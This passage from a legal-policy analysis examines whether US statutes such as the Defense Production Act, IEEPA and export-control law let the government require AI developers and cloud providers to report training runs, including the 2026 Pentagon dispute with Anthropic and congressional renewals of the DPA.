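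Mehra would let a President go further and require developers to evaluate and train their models to counter attacks by adversaries. Section 705 alone would hardly support that. The government would have to use Title I to compel work from a company. A Lawfare article on whether the President could make companies submit models for vetting describes the DPA as an unlikely basis for doing so.

### Title I and the threat against Anthropic

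Title I gives the President two powers. Under the *priorities* power, the President can make a company accept a defense order and fill it before its other orders. Agencies regularly use this power for military purchases, including software. Under the *allocations* power, the President can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions the President considers appropriate to promote the national defense. Presidents have barely used the allocations power since the Korean War.

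Neither the priorities power nor the allocations power is a power to demand information. If the Pentagon wanted to use the priorities power to have a model tested, it would have to place an order for the testing, and presumably pay for it. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could in theory use the allocations power to build a partial licensing system, by allocating chips only to companies that met its requirements, though they describe this as unprecedentedly aggressive and unlikely. Reporting could be one of those requirements.

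Title I became a practical concern for AI on February 24, 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited the use of its model Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Hegseth had directed that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Anthropic had until February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms.

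Rozenshtein, a law professor, concluded from the available reporting that Hegseth probably had Title I in mind, and thought the legal answer depended on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the existing Claude without the contractual limits, the government could call this the same product on different terms and rely on the allocations power's broad language about conditions. Anthropic could reply that it sold no one Claude without such limits, so the Pentagon was ordering a new product.

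If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove its built-in restrictions, the result would be much easier to call a new product. Commerce's regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, unless Commerce directs otherwise. It is unclear whether the statute lets the government require a company to accept such an order. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it does. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to allow this.

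Reactions at the time reflected that uncertainty. Charlie Bullock, lead author of the Institute for Law & AI paper, thought neither side was sure to win on the contract terms. In Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, he called litigation realistic if neither side backed down. Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026), published on the day of the deadline, also described a possible "massive legal fight". Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the threat an overstep by the executive branch.

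The fight over the DPA never reached a court. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defense contractors from using its technology, but there is no public sign that it issued a DPA order. Anthropic sued to overturn the label, and the suit was still unresolved in June 2026, according to James in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. That month, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

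The episode bears on section 705 only indirectly. Rozenshtein thinks that Biden's reporting requirement made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. Hegseth's threat similarly makes that argument harder to use against reporting requirements. It also makes the Republican criticism of Biden's order look inconsistent, since Title I compulsion is far more coercive than a questionnaire. But the threat was made under a different title, so a court would still have to decide whether section 705 covers repeated reports.

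### Why no court has settled it

No court appears to have ruled on AI reporting under section 705. Bullock and colleagues knew of no lawsuit as of July 2024. There was little to challenge after that because the quarterly rule never took effect.

Companies also have little reason to be the first to refuse. Section 707 protects a company from liability for complying with a DPA rule or order, even if a court later finds the rule or order invalid. Willfully refusing to report, however, is a crime. Bullock expected Anthropic to respond to a Title I order by complying under protest and immediately asking a court to block it. That approach works less well for reports, since a company can't take back information it has already handed over. A developer that seriously objected would want a court order before the reporting deadline.

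The government may soon have to decide which statute it is relying on. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an October Axios report that a White House task force now requires AI companies to disclose and remedy security incidents involving their models. The task force called this a national security obligation but specified no penalty, and the article mentions no statute. Section 705 could plausibly support the disclosure requirement if BIS imposed it through a survey or regulation and could tie it to defense supply or homeland security, but it would not support an order to remedy the incidents.

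## Congress, the renewal of the Defense Production Act and its expiry dates

Most of the DPA, including section 705, expires on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews it, and by early December there was no sign that it had. An official who wants to use the Act to require AI reports therefore has to consider its expiry date as well as its wording. Each renewal also gives Congress a chance to forbid the use of the Act for AI.

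### Objections in Congress

Republicans began objecting to Biden's use of the DPA soon after he signed Executive Order 14110. In March 2024 a House Oversight subcommittee chaired by Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI". Critics argued that the DPA was a law for producing goods in wartime and emergencies, and that Biden was using it to supervise an industry that Congress had not chosen to regulate. That July, the Republican Party promised in its platform to repeal the whole order because it said the order hindered innovation.

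Supporters of mandatory reporting could reply that section 705 does not depend on an emergency, and that Congress had already delegated the power to gather information. The second reply is less convincing because the dispute is about whether that power covers safety reports from AI developers.

Some technology lobbying groups opposed the use of the DPA, but SIIA's comments to BIS were mostly about the details of the survey. The libertarian Cato Institute objects to much more than AI reporting. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, describes the Act as a general-purpose tool that lets presidents of both parties subsidize favored industries under an ever-expanding definition of national defense. Someone who holds that view would want a narrower Act even if no President used it for AI again.

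Members of Congress have tried to forbid particular uses of the Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) cites two bills from the 2023–2024 Congress that would have prohibited using DPA authorities for electric vehicles (H.R. 7601) and solar panels (H.R. 7602). Its examples of proposed amendments include no similar ban for AI. This may be because Trump had already given critics what they wanted by revoking Biden's order in January 2025, eight months before the Act was due for renewal.

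### From six years to ten weeks

The Act has had an expiry date since 1950, and Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, by the Congressional Research Service's count. Recent long renewals lasted five or six years. Since September 2025 Congress has managed only short ones:

| Congress acted | Law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 | September 30, 2025 |
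| November 2025, after a lapse | Public Law 119-37 | January 30, 2026 |
| December 2025 | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 | September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | Stopgap funding law for fiscal 2027 | December 11, 2026 |

The Defense Production Act lapsed in October and November 2025 during a government shutdown, and the funding law that ended the shutdown revived it. An earlier lapse, from October 1990 to August 1991, was longer. In December 2025 Congress moved the Act's expiry date to September 30, 2026, through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

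Congress passed the latest extension about a month before the Defense Production Act (DPA) was due to expire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of part of the stopgap law, changes "September 30, 2026" to "December 11, 2026" in the Act's sunset clause and alters nothing else in the DPA. The Senate passed the stopgap 90-6 on August 8 and the House passed it 370-48 on September 1, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Trump signed it the next day. *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, from the subcontractors' trade group ASA, confirms that the DPA extension stayed in the bill.

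December 11 is a week before this Congress is scheduled to adjourn, according to the public power association APPA. Congress could extend the Act again in another stopgap, but the spending bills were still unsettled in late November. Beinart (2026) reported in *Coons* on November 23 that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defense spending subcommittee thought Congress still had to work out the 2027 appropriations.

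Congress renewed the Act three times after the AI survey of January 2024, but this gives a government lawyer only a weak argument that Congress accepted BIS's reading of section 705. Courts are wary of inferring approval from silence, and a clause that only changes an expiry date is close to silence. Biden's order had also been revoked before the first of these renewals, so members had no active AI reporting program to approve or reject.

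### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

On September 18, 2026, sixteen days after Trump signed the ten-week extension, Fox News reported his claim that the federal government could already rein in AI threats using the DPA and existing national security laws (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). Experts warned that nobody had tested these Cold War-era tools against frontier models.

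The claim is partly right about information-gathering. BIS surveyed AI developers under section 705 in 2024 and could do so again while the Act is in force. But the government can use a survey only to learn about a threat, not to stop it. Requiring standing reports would depend on a disputed reading of section 705, and it remains uncertain whether the government can compel work under Title I, even after the Pentagon threatened to use that power against Anthropic.

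The claim that existing law is enough also assumes that the Act will remain in force. If Congress treated the bills that would create a new reporting duty as unnecessary, the President would depend on a statute that Congress had just renewed for ten weeks at a time and could narrow at the next renewal.

### What H.R. 7688 would change

H.R. 7688 is the main proposal for a long renewal. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, introduced it with two other Republicans and two Democrats on February 25, 2026. That was the day after Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened Anthropic, although a bill of that length must have been in preparation for some time. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41-0 on April 15.

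The committee's version, the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), neither endorses nor forbids AI reporting. It mentions AI only once, in a list of technologies that a new subcommittee should consider studying. Its changes to section 705, which would become section 305, matter much more for AI reporting and would make a reporting duty harder to defend.

The bill deletes "or appropriate, in his discretion" from section 705's test for reports, leaving only "necessary". It also changes the sentence on industry studies to cover information "essential" to perform a study rather than information obtained "in order to" perform one.

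Those few words are the government's best textual argument for requiring AI reports. Without them, BIS would have to explain why each report was necessary, and why it could not study AI supply without it. Courts sometimes read "necessary" loosely, to mean useful, but they would find that harder here because Congress would have deliberately struck out the looser word beside it. BIS could probably still ask how many chips a company has, but it might not be able to ask whether a model can copy itself, which already had a thin connection to defense supply.

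The bill raises the maximum fine for willfully refusing to report from $10,000 to $100,000. This may change very little, because the general sentencing statute already allows fines of $100,000 for individuals and $200,000 for organizations. The bill makes the same increase in the penalty for officials who disclose confidential information obtained under the section.

A new subsection would prohibit using the power to obtain "sensitive personally identifiable information", which the bill defines as personal information whose loss or disclosure could cause an individual substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. This would not affect figures for training compute and cluster capacity, but BIS would have to be more careful when asking which employees can copy the model weights or which individual customers rented a cluster. It could ask for job titles and numbers of people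 instead of names.

Some of the other changes would help BIS. The bill would add preparation for public health emergencies to the definition of national defense, giving BIS a firmer basis for asking about biological weapons. It would also raise the cap on unspent money in the fund that pays for Title III subsidies from $750 million to $2 billion. The government can more easily explain why it needs to know what an industry is making when it spends more on that industry's capacity.

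The new Subcommittee on Emerging Technology would belong to the Defense Production Act Committee, the interagency body that coordinates use of the Act. It would analyze how selected technologies affect activities essential to national defense and how agencies and industries could use them to become more efficient and fill supply gaps. Part of this analysis would appear in the committee's annual report. The bill gives the subcommittee no power to question companies, but BIS could argue that it needed new AI data every year to support the subcommittee's work. This argument would justify an annual survey better than a quarterly one, and questions about supply better than questions about safety.

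The bill would also narrow Title I. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the President could use its priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill's text may be less restrictive, because it puts the new condition in section 101(b), which currently restricts control over the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. A single priority order from the Pentagon might therefore not need a declared emergency. Where the condition did apply, a President could try to rely on an emergency already in force, such as the one over malicious cyber activity.

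Title I contains no reporting power, so narrowing it would affect reports only indirectly. BIS argued in 2024 that the government had to be ready to make AI models available to defense manufacturers. If Congress limited some of the powers behind that argument to emergencies, the government would find it harder to justify regular peacetime reports as preparation for using those powers.

Finally, the bill would move the sunset to September 30, 2031, the change most useful to an official planning quarterly reports. But its prospects this year are poor. The Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August 13. In June, Davidson filed the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) to attach the same package to the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The House adopted a DPA renewal through 2031 during its floor debate in July and then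 passed the NDAA 216-212, according to Defense Daily. The NDAA had stalled in the Senate, according to the headline of Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026). Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in January dies and must be reintroduced.

### When a report falls due during a lapse

The duty to report may not end if the Defense Production Act lapses. Section 705, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, allows the President to obtain information "while this chapter is in effect and for a period of two years thereafter".

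The government would argue that this clause keeps reporting duties in force for two years after a lapse. If section 705 ended on the same day as the rest of the Act, the two extra years would serve no purpose, and courts try not to interpret a statute in a way that leaves some of its words without effect.

A company would argue that section 705 expires with the rest of Title VII, because the sunset clause exempts only sections 707, 708 and 721. Congress evidently could have exempted section 705 too, but did not. The company could add that reports must still help to enforce or administer the Act, and that once the Act's main powers have expired, little is left to administer except unfinished matters.

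The most sensible way to reconcile the two provisions is probably to let BIS use the two years to finish inquiries into events before the lapse, but not to require reports on future training runs. No court appears to have decided this question for AI reports, and H.R. 7688 would keep both provisions without resolving the tension between them.

Suppose BIS had adopted its 2024 proposal and the rule was in force today, with notices due on October 15 and January 15. The Act then lapses after December 11, and Congress renews it on February 1, 2027. A developer's position would depend on which deadline it had missed:

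- **The October 15 notice.** The developer broke the rule while the Act was in force. Under a general federal law on temporary statutes (1 U.S.C. 109), expiry does not wipe out penalties already incurred, so prosecutors could still bring a case.
- **Answers due on December 16.** BIS sent its follow-up questions on November 16, giving the company the usual 30 days. The demand was valid when BIS made it, but the deadline passed during the lapse. The two-year clause helps the government most here, because BIS would be completing an inquiry it had already begun.
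- **The January 15 notice.** Both the deadline and most of the plans in question come after the lapse. The company has a good argument that it owes nothing. Even if a court later disagreed, prosecutors would struggle to prove that a company relying on the sunset clause had willfully broken the law.

Renewal on February 1 would not necessarily make the missing January notice due. Congress could treat the Act as though it had never lapsed, which might revive the obligation to file. But the Constitution's ban on retroactive criminal laws would still bar criminal punishment for an omission that was lawful in January.

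If the January notice was never due, the next one would arrive on April 15, 182 days after the October 15 notice. A cluster at the reporting threshold can finish a reportable run in about a month, so it could complete six in that time, one after another. Any run planned after October 15 and finished before April 15 might never appear in a notice, because the draft rule covered only future activity.

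A quarterly notice due on October 15, 2025 would have fallen during the Act's 2025 lapse, which began on October 1 and ended in mid-November.

BIS could reduce the damage from a lapse by writing the rule to require companies to report, within a few days of any renewal, every run they had started or planned during the lapse. It could also send a one-time survey well before an expiry date, with answers due before that date. Neither step would require anyone to report during the lapse.

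The Pentagon has a possible fallback in a separate statute, 10 U.S.C. 4818, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Data collection authority of President*. It gives the President almost the same power to require reports from any person, but unlike section 705, it does not expire with the DPA. The reports must serve certain chapters of the military code on the defense industrial base, and the President must first issue regulations controlling how officials use the power. BIS's existing survey rules rest on the DPA, so the government would probably need new ones before it could switch to this statute.

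## Emergency economic powers and domestic cloud services

Unlike the Defense Production Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has no expiry date and explicitly lets the President demand reports about individual transactions, including future ones. But IEEPA requires the government to show a foreign connection, which is easy when a cloud company has a foreign customer and very hard when an American laboratory trains a model on its own machines.

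### How the emergency power works

The President must first identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from a source wholly or substantially outside the United States to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The President then declares a national emergency over that threat, reports to Congress immediately on the reasons and the planned measures, and reports again at least every six months.

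The declaration lets the President use the powers in section 1702 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential authorities*, to investigate, regulate, block or prohibit dealings in "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest". The person or property involved must also be subject to American jurisdiction, as an American cloud company always is.

When using those powers, the President can require "any person" to keep full records of a transaction and to report on it under oath before, during or after it takes place. The government can also demand the underlying contracts and letters. A duty to report planned training runs depends on timing, and section 705 of the DPA is less specific about it.

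IEEPA also provides stronger precedent than the DPA for recurring reports. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers most sanctions, requires banks and other companies to report frozen property within ten business days of freezing it, and then every year for as long as they hold it. When BIS proposed quarterly AI reports under the DPA, it could cite only its own one-time surveys as precedent.

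A reporting rule has to meet both foreign requirements, so it must address a threat from abroad and regulate something in which a foreign person has an interest. If foreign spies were trying to steal model weights from a laboratory in California, the President could declare an emergency because the threat comes from abroad. That alone would not let the President regulate the laboratory's training runs, because no foreign person has an interest in them.

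### The orders on cloud customers

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021. It was aimed at hackers who rent American servers, launch attacks from them, and switch to new servers before investigators can identify who they are. The order covered "infrastructure as a service", the rental of computing power and storage on which customers run their own software. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and keep records on them. Commerce could also ban or restrict accounts linked to particular foreign persons or countries. The order relied on the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in April 2015.

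Biden's Executive Order 14110 relied on the same emergency to require reports on foreign customers' training runs, and it extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American cloud services.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed rules for both orders in January 2024, in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A provider would have had to find out whether each customer and all of the customer's beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own it) were American. If it could not establish that they were, it would have had to collect and verify details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and internet addresses, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe. Providers would also have had to certify their procedures to Commerce every year and report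 any transaction they knew could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. Comments closed on April 29, 2024, and BIS has never issued a final rule. Two years later, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker, still listed the proposal's comments as being processed.

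When Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Commerce lost its IEEPA authority to demand reports on training runs, because that authority came from the order itself. It could still conduct DPA surveys under a 2012 delegation. Trump did not revoke Order 13984 that day, so Commerce could also still try to finish the identity-check requirements. Requiring training-run reports under IEEPA would take a new presidential order.

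That order would probably meet less resistance than another attempt under the DPA. Bullock and colleagues found that Biden's use of IEEPA was considerably less controversial than his use of section 705. They point to the President's greater authority over foreign actors, Trump's own earlier order, and bipartisan agreement on keeping advanced AI from China. But the cloud industry group i2Coalition (2024) told Commerce that the proposal had "fatal flaws" and would harm internet companies and the privacy of users around the world.

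### A Chinese company renting American servers

Emergency economic powers clearly cover a Chinese company's rental of servers in Virginia from an American provider. The rental is a transaction with a foreign national, so the government can order the provider to report it before training begins.

It is harder to tell whether the report deals with the declared emergency, which concerns cyberattacks rather than AI in general. BIS's list of malicious uses is broad and includes finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing secrets, and spreading disinformation. Almost any large language model could help with one of these. A very large weather-forecasting model probably could not, and a provider could fairly object to reporting it. The President could remove that objection by declaring a new emergency over foreign adversaries' access to advanced AI.

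Export controls fit this case less well because BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule, from November 2026, narrows that position, but mainly for chips used in foreign data centers rather than the servers in Virginia.

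Some companies told Commerce in 2021 that malicious actors know how to get around identity checks. That is a serious problem when a hacker needs one server for an afternoon, but much less so for a reportable training run. A run at the threshold of 10^26 operations needs something like 100,000 H100 chips for a month, and a customer would struggle to rent them without the provider learning who was paying. The customer could still split the work among several providers or use an American front company, so checking beneficial owners matters more than checking the customer's name.

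### An American subsidiary of a foreign company

If the Chinese company rents the servers through a Delaware subsidiary, the customer is legally American. Biden's order required a report when a "foreign person" transacted with the provider, so on a strict reading the subsidiary's training run might not require one. The identity check in the 2024 proposal would have covered the subsidiary's foreign owners, but a provider could have verified them and still concluded that it had no training run to report.

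IEEPA itself probably reaches further than the order did, because it covers property in which a foreign national has "any interest". In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity. The court held that foreigners' beneficial interests were enough, even if an American corporation held legal title. The government could make a similar argument to demand reports from a foreign company's wholly owned American subsidiary, even if the subsidiary trained the model on its own machines. A new order could avoid most of the dispute by expressly covering American companies under foreign control.

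The argument weakens as the foreign share shrinks. If a foreign sovereign wealth fund owned 3 percent of an American AI developer, the government could argue that the fund had some interest in everything the developer owned. But most large public companies have foreign shareholders, so the same reasoning would extend a law about foreign transactions to nearly all big business. A court would probably look for foreign control of the developer, or at least a foreign interest in the particular machines or model.

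### An American laboratory on its own machines

The case that matters most for frontier AI is an American-owned laboratory training a model in its own American data center. IEEPA hardly applies to this case because the laboratory rents nothing to or from foreigners.

The reporting clause would not support a general duty for laboratories to report how they use their chips domestically, because the President can require reports only "in exercising" the main powers over foreign dealings. It would support questions about whether a laboratory had resold its chips abroad. The clause covers property in which a foreign national "has or has had any interest". The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, so a foreign company once had an interest in most of the chips in American data centers. Without the "in exercising" limit, a literal reading would let the government question anyone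 who owns an imported car, and would let BIS question any laboratory about its cluster.

The better option is to regulate the laboratory's sales to foreign customers. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could make American developers undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions to an AI service abroad. A less demanding version would only require them to report the model's training compute and test results before selling abroad. This would cover most commercial developers, since few want to give up foreign sales. But the reports would normally come after the training run, when foreign sales begin, and a laboratory that kept a model for its own use would never have to report it. The exception that Congress wrote into IEEPA to protect the flow of information would also be an obstacle to a rule about selling a model's answers abroad.

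### The Berman Amendment

The Berman Amendment, named after Representative Howard Berman of California, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whatever their format and whether or not the exchange is commercial. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. It listed books, films, photographs, compact disks and news feeds as examples. The exception does not cover materials subject to certain export controls against terrorism and weapons proliferation, or conduct that the espionage laws forbid. A separate exception protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

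Renting out chips is a computing service, so the amendment should not stop the government from regulating the rental itself. Model weights are harder to classify. As numbers in a file, they could count as information in an unusual format, but people use them to make a computer do something rather than read them. Bullock and colleagues consider it unclear whether sending weights overseas falls within the exception.

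Chatbot answers look much more like information. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) cites the Berman Amendment's exception for informational materials as one reason IEEPA would have been a shaky basis for Commerce's June order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models. Commerce used export-control law instead, but the company Legion Legaltech still raised the informational-materials argument in a lawsuit filed against the order on June 23. The essay also notes that the Treasury's version of the exception protects only materials that already exist. A government lawyer could use that limit to defend reports on planned training runs, since those models do not exist yet.

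Reporting requirements are also easier to defend under the Berman Amendment, which takes away the power to "regulate or prohibit" but does not mention the power to investigate or require reports. The government can argue that a company that has filed a report is still free to send its information anywhere. This argument is strong for a simple notice requirement, but weak if a company may not sell access to its model until it files the report, because the government is then also holding back the information.

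### The TikTok and WeChat rulings

The best evidence of how judges apply the exception to technology companies comes from 2020. That August, Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with the Chinese owners of the video app TikTok and the messaging app WeChat. He relied on a 2019 emergency over foreign threats to American communications technology. Commerce then listed the prohibited transactions, which included offering the apps in app stores and providing internet hosting for them.

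In the TikTok cases, the government argued that it was regulating business deals between companies, not users' speech. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington rejected this argument in September 2020. He found that the ban on downloads probably indirectly regulated informational materials and personal communications, and in December he blocked the remaining restrictions, including the one on hosting. Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania had also blocked the restrictions in October, in a suit by people who made videos for the app. The government did not lose because TikTok's American business, then a subsidiary of the foreign company ByteDance, was incorporated in the United States.

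Judge Laurel Beeler in California blocked the WeChat ban on different grounds. She found that it raised serious First Amendment questions because many Chinese speakers in the United States had no real substitute for the app.

All of these were preliminary rulings, and Biden revoked both bans in June 2021 before any appeals court had settled the meaning of the exception. But if Commerce forbade American companies to host a foreign chatbot, a judge could well follow the same reasoning and treat the ban as an indirect restriction on what the chatbot's users read and write. A requirement to report that a foreign company has rented 100,000 chips has much less to do with anyone's speech.

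### What the tariff ruling means for reports

In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that to "regulate" ordinarily means to control something by rule, which covers much of what governments do. But he found that the word does not usually include taxing, and the government could not name any other statute in which it did. "Regulate" is also one of nine verbs in the same sentence of IEEPA, and none of the others concerns raising revenue. Roberts reasoned that Congress would have mentioned tariffs if it had meant to allow them, as it does in its tariff laws.

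The same method of reading favors requiring reports on foreign cloud customers. IEEPA does mention reports, in a separate paragraph, and "investigate" is the first of its nine verbs. The Court also weighed against the tariffs the fact that no President had imposed any under IEEPA in almost fifty years, whereas OFAC's reporting rules are long established. Unlike a tariff, a reporting requirement raises no revenue. Officials should not add a fee to pay for the program, because a charge on every foreign account could look like the kind of power the Court refused to find in IEEPA.

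The ruling further weakens the already weak argument that IEEPA reaches a laboratory training on its own machines. Roberts described the statute's nine powers as ways of sanctioning foreign actors or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". A cloud provider with a Chinese customer fits the second description, but the laboratory does not. The government had also argued that IEEPA must allow tariffs because it allows a complete ban on imports, which is harsher. The Court rejected that reasoning because it considered tariffs a different kind of power. So the government could not safely argue that its power to ban a laboratory's foreign sales lets it impose any lesser burden on the laboratory at home.

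Of the six justices in the majority, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine because of the size of the power claimed, and they refused to make an exception for emergency laws. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The Court expressly declined to define the full extent of the President's power to regulate imports under IEEPA, so the ruling does not directly settle any question about reporting.

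### Penalties and yearly renewal

IEEPA's penalties are large enough to matter to a cloud company. The maximum civil penalty is $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and the Treasury had raised the fixed amount to $377,700 for inflation by January 2025. The government can impose a civil penalty without proving that the violation was willful. A willful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum criminal penalties under section 705 of the DPA are a $10,000 fine and one year in prison.

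The "twice the transaction" rule could produce a very large penalty for a missing training report. A run at the 10^26 threshold takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay $140 million and the provider's maximum penalty would be $280 million. The provider would argue that a missing form has no transaction value, so only the fixed amount should apply.

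IEEPA also protects a provider from liability for handing over a customer's details in good faith under a valid order, even if it had promised the customer confidentiality. Anyone who causes a violation is also liable, so a customer that lied about its ownership could face its own penalty.

An IEEPA reporting duty depends on a national emergency that is still in effect. Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency ends after a year unless the President publishes a notice continuing it. The anniversary of the malicious-cyber emergency is April 1. An official planning to rely on that emergency should check the Federal Register for the current year's notice. If a President failed to publish the notice in time, Commerce would need a new declaration before it could require further reports.

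Presidents routinely renew these emergencies. The first one under IEEPA, which President Carter declared in 1979 over the hostages in Iran, is still in force. Congress did not try to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023, according to Casey (2024) of the Congressional Research Service. To end one, Congress must pass a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Unlike a reporting duty under the DPA, one under IEEPA therefore does not depend on Congress renewing the underlying law, but a new President can end it on the first day in office.

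## Export-control law, model weights and services by Americans

Export controls need neither a declared emergency nor periodic renewal, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives them a permanent basis in statute, as Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018) explains. BIS applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In June 2026 the Commerce Department used these powers against two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic took both offline worldwide. But ECRA covers exports and Americans' help to foreign programs, and a company can train a very large model without either.

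### Items, exports and activities

ECRA gives the President two kinds of control, both set out in the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. The first covers the export of items (goods, software and technology), their re-export from one foreign country to another, and their "in-country transfer" from one party to another within a foreign country. The second covers activities of "United States persons", wherever they are, that relate to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, a few similar projects, or foreign military, security or intelligence services.

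Under the *deemed export* rule, a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. American permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, but engineers on work visas are, so a laboratory in San Francisco can export source code by giving such an engineer access to it.

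Almost every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR", including the chips in an American data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that the phrase defines BIS's jurisdiction, and that an exporter needs a license only if another part of the regulations requires one. Published information and software are mostly outside the regulations.

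### How a license can carry a reporting duty

ECRA lets Commerce attach conditions to a license, require compliance measures, and obtain whatever information is "necessary to carry out" the Act. For enforcement, it can also require and inspect the records of any person subject to the Act (the provision is reproduced on FindLaw). Suppose a developer needed a license to copy its model weights to a data center in London. BIS could ask in the application how much training compute the model took and require the developer, as a condition of the license, to report any later theft or further training. Breaking a license condition violates ECRA, which carries penalties similar to IEEPA's.

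An exemption from licensing can also require a report. Under the EAR, a company may re-export some foreign technology without a license if controlled American technology makes up only a small share of its value, but the company must first file a one-time report. BIS could design a rule on model weights the same way, exempting exports to allied countries if the developer reports the training run that produced the weights. ECRA's confidentiality clause would cover these reports, and most developers would probably prefer filing one to applying for a license.

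All of this starts from a license requirement, so BIS first has to control something that AI developers export.

### The control on model weights

For a few months in 2025, the U.S. export-control list included the weights of some AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them that January, in the last days of the Biden administration, through the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which was also the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110. Exporting such weights would have required a license for any destination, with an exception for companies based in certain allied countries.

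Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, BIS announced that it planned to rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told the bureau not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). BIS said it would publish a formal notice in the Federal Register. More than a year later, the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) described ECCN 4E091 as "currently not enforced". An official who wanted to revive the control should therefore check whether BIS ever formally removed it.

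ECCN 4E091 would have produced few reports about training. A developer that kept its weights on American servers and sold access over the internet would not have exported them, so it would have had nothing to file. But the entry showed that BIS can define a controlled item by its training compute. Its legal basis was also fairly secure, because the weights are, as *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) puts it, "the actual technology item itself".

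### Services by Americans

Under ECRA's power over activities, section 744.6 of the regulations (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*) requires Americans to get a license to "support" certain foreign programs, even when no item moves. Support includes performing any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist or benefit those programs. The programs are mostly for weapons of mass destruction, but in January 2021 BIS published a rule in the Federal Register adding military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries.

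Congress widened the underlying power in December 2022 to include foreign security services. In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed using this power to extend the rule to ordinary military users and civilian intelligence, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). As of August 2026, the rule in force still did not extend beyond military intelligence.

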